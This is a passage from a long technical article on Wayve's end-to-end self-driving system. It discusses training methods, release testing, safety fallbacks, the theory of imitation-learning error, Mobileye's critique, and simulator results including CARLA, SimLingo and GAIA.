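The other kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a reward for good results, such as steady progress, and a penalty for bad ones, such as a collision. Unlike the imitation loss, the reward can count half a metre towards the cyclist as much worse than half a metre along an empty road. Trial and error on a public street would be dangerous, so most of this learning has to happen in simulation. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that in 2018 Wayve trained a driving model partly inside a tiny world model, which had 100,000 adjustable numbers and predicted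 an image of the road measuring 30 by 3 pixels.

Wayve's recent job advertisements show that its work on reinforcement learning continues. In *Machine Learning Engineer* (2025), the company asked for experience with reward modelling, which means training a second model to score driving, and with offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded driving in place of live trials. It also advertised for an intern to help vehicles learn complex behaviour from experience, including in simulation. Companies hire people to explore many methods that never reach a product, so the advertisements don't show that reinforcement learning shaped the model in the London cars, though it would be a little surprising if it had played no part.

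### Testing and releasing a new version

Around 50 developers work on Wayve's one main production model. Retraining it to handle parked vans better may make it worse at approaching zebra crossings, because the same weights control both. In a modular stack, changing one module can also cause problems in others, but engineers can at least test that module alone. With a single network, they need to test everything again for each new version.

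Wayve tests new versions in simulation and on the road, and each model goes through an internal step that Kendall calls "safety licensing" before it is put in a car. According to the University of Cambridge, road tests expose the software to varied conditions, and simulation allows checks on a large scale. Kendall says measurement is one of the main areas that still need research, including how to detect when a new version is worse and how to build a simulator that matches the real world closely enough. Wayve itself therefore regards the checks that safety depends on before a release as unfinished.

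The base model changes monthly, but the software in the London cars may not. Wayve has not said how often it updates the cars, or what a new version must achieve before it is installed. If the software changes six times during the year, the trial's intervention count for the whole year will combine results from seven versions.

### Checks and fallbacks

A driving system can go wrong because a part breaks, such as when a camera fails or the computer overheats, or because the network chooses a bad path even though everything works as designed. Engineers call protection against breakdowns functional safety. Kendall said that Wayve's design has to provide it, and that the company also needs a "behavioral safety case", an argument that the driving itself is safe.

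The usual protection against breakdowns is redundancy, with a second part ready to take over. Kendall described a good platform for eyes-off or driverless cars as one with surround cameras, surround radar and a front lidar, which together provide "the necessary redundancy". The London Mach-Es appear to have no lidar, so they would lack part of the sensor set he wants in a driverless car. This fits the companies' plan to use carmakers' Level 4-capable vehicles for their larger robotaxi fleets. It also suggests that Wayve will probably remove the driver in a different car, and will have to show that results from the Mach-Es still apply.

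If something fails during one of Uber's trips, the licensed human driver is the fallback. Kendall told MPs in 2022 that a car that loses communication or has an incorrect map should keep going or get to a safe position, for instance by pulling over. This was a design goal, and no public document confirms that the London cars can do it unaided.

Bad paths are the harder problem. Waymo has an independent layer that can block a path its learned model proposes, but Wayve is wary of adding such rules. Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice president of AI, told Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. Kendall said that systems combining a rule-based stack with a learned one can "get the worst of both worlds".

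This argument has some merit. A rule that forbids passing within a metre of a cyclist works in the street with the van. But if the cyclist wobbles and falls towards the car, every available path may break the rule, and the software then needs another way to choose the least bad one. This shows only that rules can't cover everything, not that a simple rule does harm as a last check in the thousands of ordinary cases where it gives the right answer. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same article that Wayve's method for unusual situations is one approach and that others may also succeed.

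The two Wayve executives' public statements leave open whether the London software has any hand-written limits, such as a maximum speed or a cap on how sharply the car can steer. Such limits would be easy to add, and most engineers would want them.

Wayve and WMG, the University of Warwick department where Khastgir works, also developed a method for testing whether a self-driving system's training data is good enough, according to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). The method starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. If the domain includes narrow streets on wet nights, the data should include enough examples of them. A wider project between the two, DriveSafeAI, also covers generating test scenarios, software design, model evaluation and whether simulations can be trusted,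 as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports. A learned driver needs data with good coverage, but a network can still learn the wrong patterns from good data. The partnership also means that Khastgir's department is not fully independent of Wayve when he comments on the company.

### Asking the network to explain itself

Nissan, which plans to put Wayve's software in its cars, is still getting used to the system's approach to safety. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, called the system the "most advanced" but said it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Kendall accepts part of the complaint. He thinks it is naive to expect to trace a complex intelligent machine's action to a single line of code, but says engineers now have good tools for studying how such networks work.

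Wayve's LINGO models connect driving with language. The first version, in 2023, commented on a drive and answered questions about it. At the time, it was about 60% as accurate as a person, according to Fortune (2023). LINGO-2 also drives. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision model turns the camera images into tokens, the small units that language models work with. A language model uses these tokens and the car's speed and route to predict a path, then writes a comment. In the street with the van, it might write that it is slowing down because a cyclist is coming.

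A comment such as "slowing for the cyclist" is useful if it gives the real reason the car slowed, but this is hard to establish. The model learned to write comments that resemble what people say about driving, and people say this when there is a cyclist and the car is slowing. The model can therefore learn to write it in those circumstances even if the car is slowing mostly because of a narrow gap beside a van. A better test than whether the comment sounds sensible would be to remove the cyclist from the images. If the car still slows, the explanation was wrong.

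Passengers in London probably can't ask their car questions yet. Kendall said in autumn 2025 that the LINGO demonstrations had run "offboard", meaning not on the car's own computer, because the hardware on the market was too weak. He expected the Thor computer in the next generation to be powerful enough. The University of Cambridge, however, calls LINGO the first language-driving model tested on public roads. These accounts could both be true if the road tests used extra or remote computing, but neither Kendall nor the university explains the difference. Kendall imagines regulators one day asking the system in plain language why it did something, but they would still need a way to check its answers.

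### What Wayve has not disclosed

Wayve hasn't published the size of the London model. The size would show how much computing power the cars need and whether a cheaper production car could run the same software, though a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

The lack of a figure for the hours of London driving in the training data is a more serious gap. Whether Wayve can expand as quickly as it promises depends on whether its system needed closer to 500 hours or 500,000 to learn London. Kendall has given a rough figure of hundreds of hours for moving from Britain to the United States, but that was for adapting a model that could already drive.

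The most important safety question is whether any hand-written constraints can override the network, and what they are. Engineers can examine such constraints separately from the network, and a passenger could know at least a few things the car will not do. Without them, the evidence for safe driving has to come almost entirely from watching how the network behaves.

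## What theory says about the two designs

No theorem can settle whether the Wayve AI Driver is safe in London, partly because Wayve has published too little for outsiders to check a theorem's assumptions. Theory can still help identify the conditions each design depends on and how badly the design could fail if they aren't met.

### The case for end-to-end learning

*Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which Kendall co-wrote, sets out Wayve's reasoning. It gives the example of a person walking with a bicycle. If the object list has entries only for "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the perception module has to pick one, and the planner can't recover what the label left out.

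In symbols, let x be the sensor data and g(x) the summary that perception passes on. If L is the average driving error and π is any way of choosing a path, then

min L(π(x)) ≤ min L(π(g(x)))

where each side takes the best possible π. This is true because any planner that works from the summary is also a way of driving from the sensor data: compute the summary, then plan. Throwing information away can never improve the best possible driver.

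The two sides are equal, though, if the modular stack's summary contains everything that affects the decision. Engineers can add "person pushing a bicycle" to the list, or pass embeddings between modules as Waymo now does. The inequality also compares the best possible systems, while a company has to use the system its training produces.

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who run the driving-technology company Mobileye, are the best-known critics of the end-to-end approach. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), they accept that intermediate concepts introduce some error, but argue that a car's limited computer restricts an end-to-end network too, and that Waymo's record shows this error can be small enough.

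Another argument is that end-to-end training adjusts every part for the final goal. Engineers who train a perception module on its own may penalise a missed litter bin as heavily as a missed cyclist. If the training signal comes from the car's path, missing the cyclist produces the larger error and the larger correction. Hawke and colleagues add that prediction can't be cleanly separated from planning, because what the cyclist does depends on whether the car pulls out. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about errors that build up from one module to the next.

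Joint training only works if the training signal rewards the right behaviour. Imitation rewards driving like a human, which is not quite the same as driving safely. Joint training can also be combined with intermediate results, as Waymo does.

Wayve's third argument is that performance grows with data. Hawke and colleagues say hand-designed interfaces limit the benefit of extra data, and cite language modelling and game playing as fields where learning from data prevailed. The comparison with games is somewhat weak, because a program can lose many games without hurting anyone. The argument also fails if new recordings mostly repeat old ones, or if improvement is too slow to be economical. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that current methods could probably reach full autonomy with unlimited data, but that this isn't economically or technically feasible. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly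 about how fast a learned system can improve.

### How small errors compound

A driving network that steers slightly wrong changes what its cameras see next, and may end up somewhere no human driver in the recordings ever was. This differs from labeling photographs, where a mistake on one doesn't change which one the network gets next.

Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability e at each step, measured in situations that human drivers got into. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). Now assume the worst, that after one mistake the car is lost and gets every remaining step wrong. That costs T − t + 1 mistakes out of T steps, so the expected total is

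Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1)(T − t + 1) ≤ eT(T + 1)/2

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. The total can therefore grow with the square of the journey's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this informal derivation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the formal result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier: the extra cost is at most eT², and in some problems it really does grow that way.

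If e = 0.001 and T = 1,000 (100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the bound eT² is 1,000 mistakes, which means only that the car could get every step wrong. The sum itself is about 368. If the network has the same error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, and each mistake affects only one step, the expected total is eT, or 1. Ross and colleagues write this more generally as uTe, where u is the number of steps that go wrong because of one mistake if the human expert drives from then on. If getting back on course takes 20 steps, the total is at most 20.

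These are worst-case bounds, and they don't predict how an actual car will behave. A car that has drifted 10 cm towards the kerb can still recover, because plenty of human drivers have drifted that far and corrected it.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the network drives, a human says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. Safety drivers' interventions in Wayve's cars provide similar data, but only for situations where the driver decided to act.

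Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* why plain imitation often does better than the bound. If the network can reproduce the human exactly, enough data drives e to zero. If it can't, and the recordings leave out situations it will reach, mistakes will inevitably grow with eT² without more help from a human. They think many real problems lie in between, where the recordings include every relevant situation at least occasionally. If the network reaches no situation more than C times as often as the human did, the bound falls to TCue. With C = 10 and u = 1, the bound in the example is 10 mistakes instead of 1,000. A good simulator can also remove the factor of C.

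A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), proved that the quadratic growth disappears for a consistent expert if training uses the probability-based loss described earlier and the network can represent the expert. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with T, even when the system being controlled settles on its own after a disturbance. The 2024 result requires the network to match the expert's exact action most of the time, which no network will do when the action is a steering angle.

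Exceptions to the exponential result include networks that commit to several actions at once, networks whose randomness varies with the situation, and recordings that spread widely enough around the usual path. Wayve's international data may well have that spread, but the benefit depends on whether the data includes the particular ways Wayve's network goes wrong. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that errors often grew after they entered an imitation system, and recommended explicitly training such systems to recover.

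The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest growth with T comes more from networks that cannot match the expert than from a shortage of examples. This matters for a car because its network has to fit on an onboard computer and may lack information the human driver had, such as the sound of a siren.

### Causal confusion

A network can also predict human driving well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recordings but fails on the road, because the light doesn't come on until the network itself brakes.

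A car's own speed can cause the same problem without any dashboard light. Suppose a human waits behind the parked van for six seconds and the system records ten moments a second, for a total of 60. The right action is to stay stopped in 59 of them and to set off in the other. A network that learns "if stopped, stay stopped" is right 98% of the time but never sets off. Giving a network more information can therefore make it drive worse. In a simulated driving test that de Haan and colleagues cite, adding the car's past positions improved predictions of human driving but roughly doubled the average number of collisions, though the results varied widely.

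Spencer and colleagues dispute this explanation. They argue that the network has all the information it needs in such cases, and that the real problem is that its own actions change the situations it meets, as with compounding error. If they are right, practice in a simulator should be enough, but it may not be if the human was reacting to something the network can't detect. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that methods like DAgger change which situations the network trains on, but not the information available to it. A network without microphones can't detect the siren that made a human pull over, however many times engineers ask the human for the right action.

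### Mobileye's argument about data

Mobileye sells systems that compete with Wayve's, so its executives have a commercial reason to criticise the design. But their argument is mathematical, so readers can check it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) claim in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more training examples than one built from meaningful parts.

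The argument starts with testing. If a system fails once in every 1/(2e) situations, engineers need about that many situations to see one failure, which is an enormous number for a very safe system. A dangerous failure might instead require three things to go wrong together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the three are nearly independent, the chance of all three is about 1.3 in 10¹⁸. Engineers can then test each part with millions of examples instead of observing 10¹⁸ situations.

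The benefit of a second sensor depends largely on its failures being independent of the camera's. If fog makes both fail together in one of every hundred camera failures, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million, ten thousand times higher than the one in a trillion that independence would give. Checking for such links by ordinary driving would take a vast amount of data, because engineers would need to record many camera failures, which are rare. They could test the second sensor with the camera covered, but that wouldn't reproduce the fog.

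Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's example of a rare vehicle is harder to dismiss. A car passes many tractors at the roadside for every one it meets directly ahead. A module that detects vehicles can learn from all of them, whereas a network that trains only on the human driver's path learns little from a tractor that didn't affect the driving. But this is a reason to teach the network about vehicles, which doesn't require separate modules. In 2024 they said themselves that an end-to-end network with an extra output describing its surroundings needs less data and still counts as end-to-end. The "safety map" in Wayve's system may do a similar job.

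The same article estimates how long it takes to remove rare faults one by one. Its example has 1,000 faults, each occurring once in a billion hours, and a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The fleet would at first meet about one fault a day, and the article estimates that fixing 900 would take around three years. Under the same assumptions, the expected time is 1000/1000 + 1000/999 + … + 1000/101 days, or a little over six years, because each repair leaves fewer faults to find. The sum would be the same for a modular stack with the same faults.

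Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a further problem in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Ordinary scenes often have several correct responses, but each recording shows only one, so training on common scenes keeps shifting the network's parameters at random. In their model, a scene with probability p gives a useful signal proportional to pT after T training steps, against random noise proportional to √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. Learning the scene therefore takes about 1/(dp²) steps, so a scene ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many.

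The consequences depend on how many kinds of rare scene there are:

| How error falls with data | Extra data for a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|
| In proportion to 1/T | 100 times as much |
| As T^(−1/4), with a moderate share of rare scenes | 100 million times as much |
| As T^(−0.1), with a larger share | 10²⁰ times as much |

On the figures in the last row, a company could not make progress by collecting data alone. However, the model is a very simple network that is trained on each scene only as often as it naturally occurs. A company that shows the network a rare scene ten times as often needs about a hundredth of the training steps, though it still has to find enough examples. Wayve already gives extra weight to scenes that its own driving model handles badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree that end-to-end learning can work, but warn against relying only on collecting more data.

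Kendall's reply to the general complaint is that using data efficiently matters more than having a lot of it, though he hasn't answered Mobileye by name in his public interviews. He says that careful data selection helps most and that world models "recombine" real experience into new situations. That seems plausible for combining a cyclist and an opening van door that appear separately in the recordings. It is less convincing for an event unlike anything in the recordings, because the world model learns from those same recordings.

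Other theory only partly supports Mobileye. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learning from final answers with learning from every intermediate step. Learning from the steps can save data, but the saving grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where the final answer is easier to learn than the steps. These results show that the saving isn't always exponential, but they don't settle the question for driving, because both papers concern one function that a system applies repeatedly, as language models do.

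### Finding the fault in one network

Suppose a car pulls out round the van too early and the cyclist has to brake. In a modular stack, engineers can check whether the cyclist was on the object list, whether his predicted speed was right and how the planner scored the gap. In a single network, the same mistake could come from missing the cyclist, misjudging his speed or copying drivers who squeeze through, and each cause needs a different repair.

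In 2021, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve listed this among the field's unsolved challenges. They gave the example of a car that runs a red light, which may have failed to detect the light in bad weather, or may have detected it but treated it as applying to another lane. Paul Newman, founder of the self-driving company Oxbotica, told the House of Commons Transport Committee that after an incident a company should be able to "unpack" the car's decision and show that it has fixed the problem.

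Faults are also hard to fix, because retraining can make other behaviour worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, call this an "engineering nightmare". They later added that an end-to-end system moves coding mistakes into the software that selects training data rather than eliminating them. If that software fails to remove examples of drivers rolling through stop signs, the network learns to do the same.

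A modular stack makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but finding the cause doesn't guarantee a fix. Waymo identified causes for its roadworks failures and updated the software, yet its cars later entered another closure. Faults can also arise from the way modules interact, even when each works as designed. If a module is a neural network, engineers may know that it missed a traffic cone but not why.

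The 2021 Wayve paper also proposed handing control to a simpler system that stops the car when the network is too uncertain, and adding interpretable checks for specific failures. This seems to conflict with Kendall's later dismissal of hybrids. He may have meant only systems that contain a complete rule-based driver, since a narrow check for one kind of failure takes much less work to build.

### How far the objections reach

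Several of these problems come from imitation, and would shrink if a network learned in other ways. Some affect modular stacks too.

| Objection | With reinforcement learning in simulation | With intermediate outputs | In a modular stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Much weaker if the simulator is realistic | Little changed | Mostly a problem for learned planners |
| Causal confusion | Weaker, since a car that never sets off earns little reward | Somewhat weaker | A problem for learned predictors and planners |
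| Rare events | Weaker for events that engineers can simulate | Weaker for rare objects | Still a problem |
| Locating a fault | Little changed | Weaker | Weaker, except between modules |

A hand-written planner largely avoids compounding error because it calculates a path from the car's current position, even if the car is half a metre off course. A planner that learned from recordings has the same weakness as Wayve's network, even if the rest of the stack is modular.

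A network that produces intermediate outputs can still take shortcuts through other inputs. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes end-to-end designs that have separate perception and planning stages but still rely too heavily on the car's own speed and movement. Adding language may not help either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) explains that a better driving score may come from a new shortcut in the words.

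Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential result also covers offline reinforcement learning from expert recordings, one of the methods in Wayve's job advertisements. To avoid that result in general, the network has to train on the consequences of its own actions.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, shows one way to do this. Its developers trained a driving model by trial and error in simulation, giving it the exact positions of nearby road users and no human paths to copy. They then trained a camera-based network to imitate that model. This network still learns by copying, but the model it copies can provide examples of recovering from a dangerous position without putting anyone at risk. The weak point is now the simulator. In the main training set-up, other vehicles mostly followed simple rules and pedestrians replayed recorded movements, so a pedestrian could not hesitate or step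 back when the car did something unexpected.

Companies on both sides now combine the designs. Mobileye's *Compound AI* describes combining end-to-end learning with purpose-built algorithms, and Agarwal, in *Compound AI*, argues for a similar mixture at General Motors. Adding structure to a learned system can reduce the data it needs and make its faults easier to find, but engineers then have to decide which output to follow when the network and the algorithms conflict.

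## What published experiments and simulations show

Theory gives worst cases and conditions, but not how large these effects are in a working car. Wayve has measured some of them in published experiments on real roads and in simulators. Researchers elsewhere have built benchmarks that score many driving models in the same way.

### Wayve's first road experiments

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a two-seat Renault Twizy to stay in its lane by trial and error on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network received images from one roof camera, plus the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and target speed. Its reward at each moment was the car's forward speed. An attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car went above 10 km/h, so the best strategy was to keep going without needing help.

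The training used two linked networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. Training pushes this estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is 0.9, which makes distant rewards count for less. The actor chooses the actions, and training adjusts it towards those the critic rates highly. The researchers added random noise to the steering and speed so that the car would try different things.

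Driving straight at a constant speed led to 11 interventions over the 250 metres, and random driving led to 34. A network that learned directly from the camera's pixels needed one intervention, after 35 practice attempts and 37 minutes. A version that first compressed each image into a short list of numbers drove the whole road unaided after 11 attempts and 15 minutes. It had covered 195.5 metres in practice, so if that figure includes all its practice, at least 54 metres of the road were new to it.

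The experiment tested lane-following on one road, and the researchers discarded attempts in which another driver wanted to use the road. The training treated each human intervention as a failure but did not use what the human did next. Kendall and his co-authors also expected interventions to become rarer as the car improved, leaving the network with less and less to learn from.

A year later, Wayve tried imitation learning on city streets. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on up to 30 hours of human driving in a European city. They tested nine versions on two routes of about a kilometre each, covering about 34 km in total. The safety driver decided when to intervene, and an attempt ended after five interventions.

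In most versions, the image-processing layers were first trained on public image collections to recognise parts of a street scene and estimate distance. In the table, "fixed vision" means that the driving training left those layers unchanged. The last column gives the average error in speed and steering on recordings of human driving, with extra weight for unusual manoeuvres.

| Version | Metres per intervention | Error on recordings |
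|---|---|---|
| Three cameras, fixed vision | 306 | 0.071 |
| Three cameras plus motion between images, fixed vision | 253 | 0.061 |
| One camera, fixed vision | 222 | 0.063 |
| One camera, fixed vision at first, then trained end to end | 177 | 0.080 |
| One camera, fixed vision, 75% of the data | 154 | 0.099 |
| One camera, fixed vision, 50% of the data | 67 | 0.102 |
| One camera, fixed vision, 25% of the data | 44 | 0.113 |
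| One camera, end to end from scratch | 30 | 0.137 |
| One camera, pretrained vision, end to end from the start | 26 | 0.095 |

The top three versions needed 19, 21 and 23 interventions over five to six kilometres each, so their order could easily be due to chance. The gap between them and the two lowest-ranked networks is much too large to be due to chance. Hawke and colleagues concluded that learning intermediate visual representations worked significantly better than training fully end to end.

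The result is awkward for Wayve, which now promotes end-to-end learning, but it came from very little data. The fixed layers had already learned from large image collections, while the network that started from scratch had only the 30 hours. The experiment shows that end-to-end training does badly when data is scarce, but it doesn't show how well it works with the tens of petabytes that Wayve has now.

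With four times as much training data, the one-camera network drove 222 metres per intervention instead of 44. However, the researchers made the smaller data sets by discarding the most recent recordings. They collected the data in winter and tested in spring, so the smaller sets also lacked the recordings closest in season to the test. The end-to-end networks drove about as well in shade as the one-camera network but poorly in bright sunlight.

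The experiment also included a remedy for causal confusion, which produces shortcuts such as "if stopped, stay stopped". During training, the researchers added random noise to the motion information about half the time, which forced the network to use other clues as well. With this treatment, the car stopped properly behind another car in 81% of 36 attempts, compared with 69% for the one-camera version, a difference of about four attempts.

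### Learning to drive in a simulator

CARLA is a free driving simulator that many research groups use. Its driving score is the percentage of the route a car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every offence, such as a collision or running a red light. A perfect score is 100.

*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) describes simulator tests of MILE, a Wayve network that learns to drive and to predict the next moments on the road at the same time. MILE learned from 32 hours of driving in four virtual towns. It copied a program that received the exact road layout and the positions of other road users from the simulator. The tests used a town and weather that were not in its training data.

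| System | Driving score | Route completed | Offence factor (100 = no offences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILE | 61.1 | 97.4% | 63.0 |
| LAV, the previous best | 46.5 | 69.8% | 73.4 |
| TransFuser | 31.0 | 47.5% | 76.8 |
| The program that MILE copied | 88.4 | 97.6% | 90.5 |

MILE used one camera and beat two systems that also had lidar. Its offence factor was worse than theirs, but it scored higher overall because it got further along the route. Comparing offences is slightly unfair to MILE, since a car that gets further has more opportunities to commit them. However, the program MILE was trained to copy got just as far with far fewer offences.

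MILE also produced a bird's-eye drawing of the road, vehicles and pedestrians, and its training included the correct drawing. Without that part of the training, its score fell from 61.1 to 55.0. This fits the argument that intermediate outputs help a learned driver, though the scores varied by three or four points between runs. In another test, the researchers cut off the camera for part of the drive, so MILE had to steer by its own predictions. It drove just as well with the camera cut off for up to 30% of the drive.

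Wayve's more recent model, *SimLingo*, adds language. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a general model with about a billion parameters that already handled images and text, then trained it on 3.1 million moments of driving in the CARLA simulator. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's data produced that driving, so SimLingo was learning to copy hand-written rules.

On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres each, SimLingo had a driving score of 85.1 and succeeded on 67% of the routes. The researchers also retrained an older network on the same data and gave it a better-tuned controller. It scored 63.5 and succeeded on 38%, so most of SimLingo's improvement came from its design rather than its data.

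Official CARLA tests use longer, secret routes, and scores there are much lower. An earlier version without language won the 2024 challenge with a driving score of 6.9 out of 100, ahead of 5.2 for the next system. It completed only 18% of the route on average, partly because the researchers programmed the car to stop after a set distance. Every further offence reduces the whole score, so stopping early made sense in the contest, but a taxi has to complete its trips.

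A good closed-loop score may not predict how well a system will do on a harder test. Renz and colleagues report that a leading system scored 66.3 on the previous version of the official test and, without retraining, 0.6 on the new one.

SimLingo also partly answers whether a driving model's words are connected to its actions. The researchers gave the model instructions such as changing lane or driving towards a traffic cone, and checked whether its planned path changed to match. The dangerous instructions were never carried out. Special training raised the success rate from under 30% to about 73%. But having the model write a comment before choosing its path made no statistically significant difference to its driving.

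The official test also has a track in which systems may use a detailed map. The earlier version of SimLingo entered both tracks with only a camera, scoring 6.3 on the track that allows maps and 6.9 on the one that doesn't. A rival that used a map, lidar and radar scored 5.5. The rival also differed in its design and training, so these results can't show how much a map helps. To measure that, researchers would need to train the same system both with and without a map. The camera-only system's two scores also suggest that a half-point difference on this test means little.

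### How GAIA generates driving video

Images from the CARLA simulator look like a computer game, so a network that drives well in CARLA may perform poorly with real images. Wayve's GAIA models generate video that looks like a real recording and changes with the car's actions.

GAIA-1 works much like a language model, which predicts the next word from the words before it. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, first turned each image into 576 tokens, each of which stands for a small patch. The model also receives a text description and two numbers for the car's action, its speed and how sharply its path curves. It then predicts the next image one token at a time. Training minimises a probability-based loss, like the one for imitation learning:

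L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(zₜ,ᵢ | earlier tokens, text, actions)

where zₜ,ᵢ is token i of the real image at time t. GAIA-1 predicts 6.25 images per second, or 3,600 tokens, and a second network turns these into smooth video at 25 images per second.

GAIA-1 is useful for testing because it can generate many futures from the same start, depending on the car's action, whereas a recording has only one. Suppose it starts with a few images of the street with the parked van. If the action is to slow down, the van should grow slowly in the following images. If the action is to steer right, the van should slide left while the oncoming cyclist gets closer.

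GAIA-1 was trained on 4,700 hours of driving that Wayve recorded in London between 2019 and 2023. Wayve therefore had at least that much London data three years before Uber's service began, though we can't infer from this figure how much of it the driving software needed. The researchers also kept recordings from some London roads out of the training data to check how well GAIA-1 performed on unfamiliar streets.

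The sampling method picked rarer recordings more often so that common conditions wouldn't dominate. If one kind of weather made up 81% of the data and another 1%, the method would reduce the ratio between them from 81:1 to 9:1. Making the shares equal would have meant throwing away too many recordings.

GAIA-2, from March 2025, gives testers much more control. The model has 8.4 billion adjustable numbers and generates up to five matching camera views of streets in Britain, the United States or Germany (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *GAIA-2*). One network compresses 24 images from a camera from about 31 million numbers to about 80,000. GAIA-2 works on this compressed video, and another network turns the result back into images.

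It generates by removing noise. In training, the researchers mix compressed real video x with random noise ε:

x_τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0.25, the mixture is one quarter video and three quarters noise. The model learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the video. To generate a new video, it starts with pure noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction until a clean video remains.

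The tester steers this process with several kinds of information:

- the car's speed and the curve of its path
- a 3D box for each road user, with its position, size, direction and type
- the country, weather and time of day
- the speed limit, lanes, crossings and state of the traffic lights

A tester can leave some details of a scene unspecified, and GAIA-2 fills them in plausibly. It can generate a scene from scratch, continue a real recording, or redraw part of a recording while leaving the rest unchanged.

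### A simulated test, step by step

These functions are enough to build a test around the van and the cyclist. The numbers are invented, and Wayve's own procedure may differ.

The tester begins with a real recording in which a Wayve car approaches a parked van on an empty street at 5 metres per second. Before changing anything, the tester has GAIA-2 generate a continuation and lets the driver model drive in it. If the driver model behaves differently from how it behaves on the real street, something in the generated images has affected it, and later results would be hard to trust.

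Next, the tester adds a cyclist 70 metres ahead, riding towards the car at 5 metres per second. The tester supplies a box for the cyclist at each moment, and GAIA-2 redraws that part of the street in every camera view that should include him. The van, the houses and the light stay the same, so if the car now drives differently, the cyclist is very probably the reason.

The driver model then receives the altered images and plans a path. Software converts the start of that path into a speed and a curve, and GAIA-2 generates the images the car would see after moving that way. The driver model then plans again. GAIA-2 takes one action for every eight images, which would be about a third of a second at 25 images per second. The car travels 1.6 metres in that time without being able to correct itself, so a test of emergency braking might need shorter steps.

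The tester also has to decide how much of the cyclist's path to set in advance. If the tester supplies boxes for the whole test, the cyclist will ride on even if the car pulls out in front of him. This makes it easy to compare two versions of the driver model, but a real cyclist would brake. If the tester supplies boxes for only the first second, GAIA-2 has to predict what the cyclist does next. He can then react to the car, but he may also do something that no real cyclist would do.

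At the end, software scores the drive. It might check for a collision, measure the smallest gap between the car and the cyclist, and record how hard the car braked and how long it took. The gap should be measured to the cyclist's position in the generated images, because GAIA-2 may not have drawn him exactly where the box was.

The tester can then change one thing at a time. If the cyclist starts 100 metres away instead of 70, for example, the car has to choose between going first and waiting. The tester could also add rain, make the scene dark or widen the van, all without putting a real cyclist in danger.

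### Do simulated and real results agree?

In 2018, Wayve's researchers used a simulator its engineers had built by hand to choose settings for the Twizy. Those settings worked on the real road, but the simulator was misleading about how to process the images. In simulation, the network learned reliably from raw pixels within ten attempts, and compressing the images helped little. On the real road, it took 35 attempts to learn from raw pixels and 11 from compressed images.

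In 2019 Hawke and colleagues also ran their one-camera network in a simulator, where it drove significantly better than on the street, though they didn't report by how much. Anyone who judged the network's safety from that simulator would have been too optimistic.

GAIA's images should reduce the part of this gap that comes from appearance. The behaviour of other road users is a separate problem, because simulated cyclists can react too late or give way too readily even on a street that looks real. Xu and colleagues write in their survey of training methods that generated data needs careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic. *World Models* (2026), another survey, calls it an open question how much photorealistic video improves planning, beyond supplying extra training data.

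Wayve could measure how well simulated and real results agree for its own software by testing ten versions of the driver model on the same routes in GAIA and on the road. If both tests ranked the versions in the same order, GAIA would be good enough for choosing between them. Deciding whether a car is safe without a driver would also require the simulated failure rate to be close to the real one, which is much harder to establish because serious failures are rare.

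### Scoring rare situations from recordings

Generating video for every test takes a lot of computing power. Open-loop testing takes less. A model plans a path from a recording, and software scores the path without a real or simulated car driving it. Waymo's WOD-E2E works this way.

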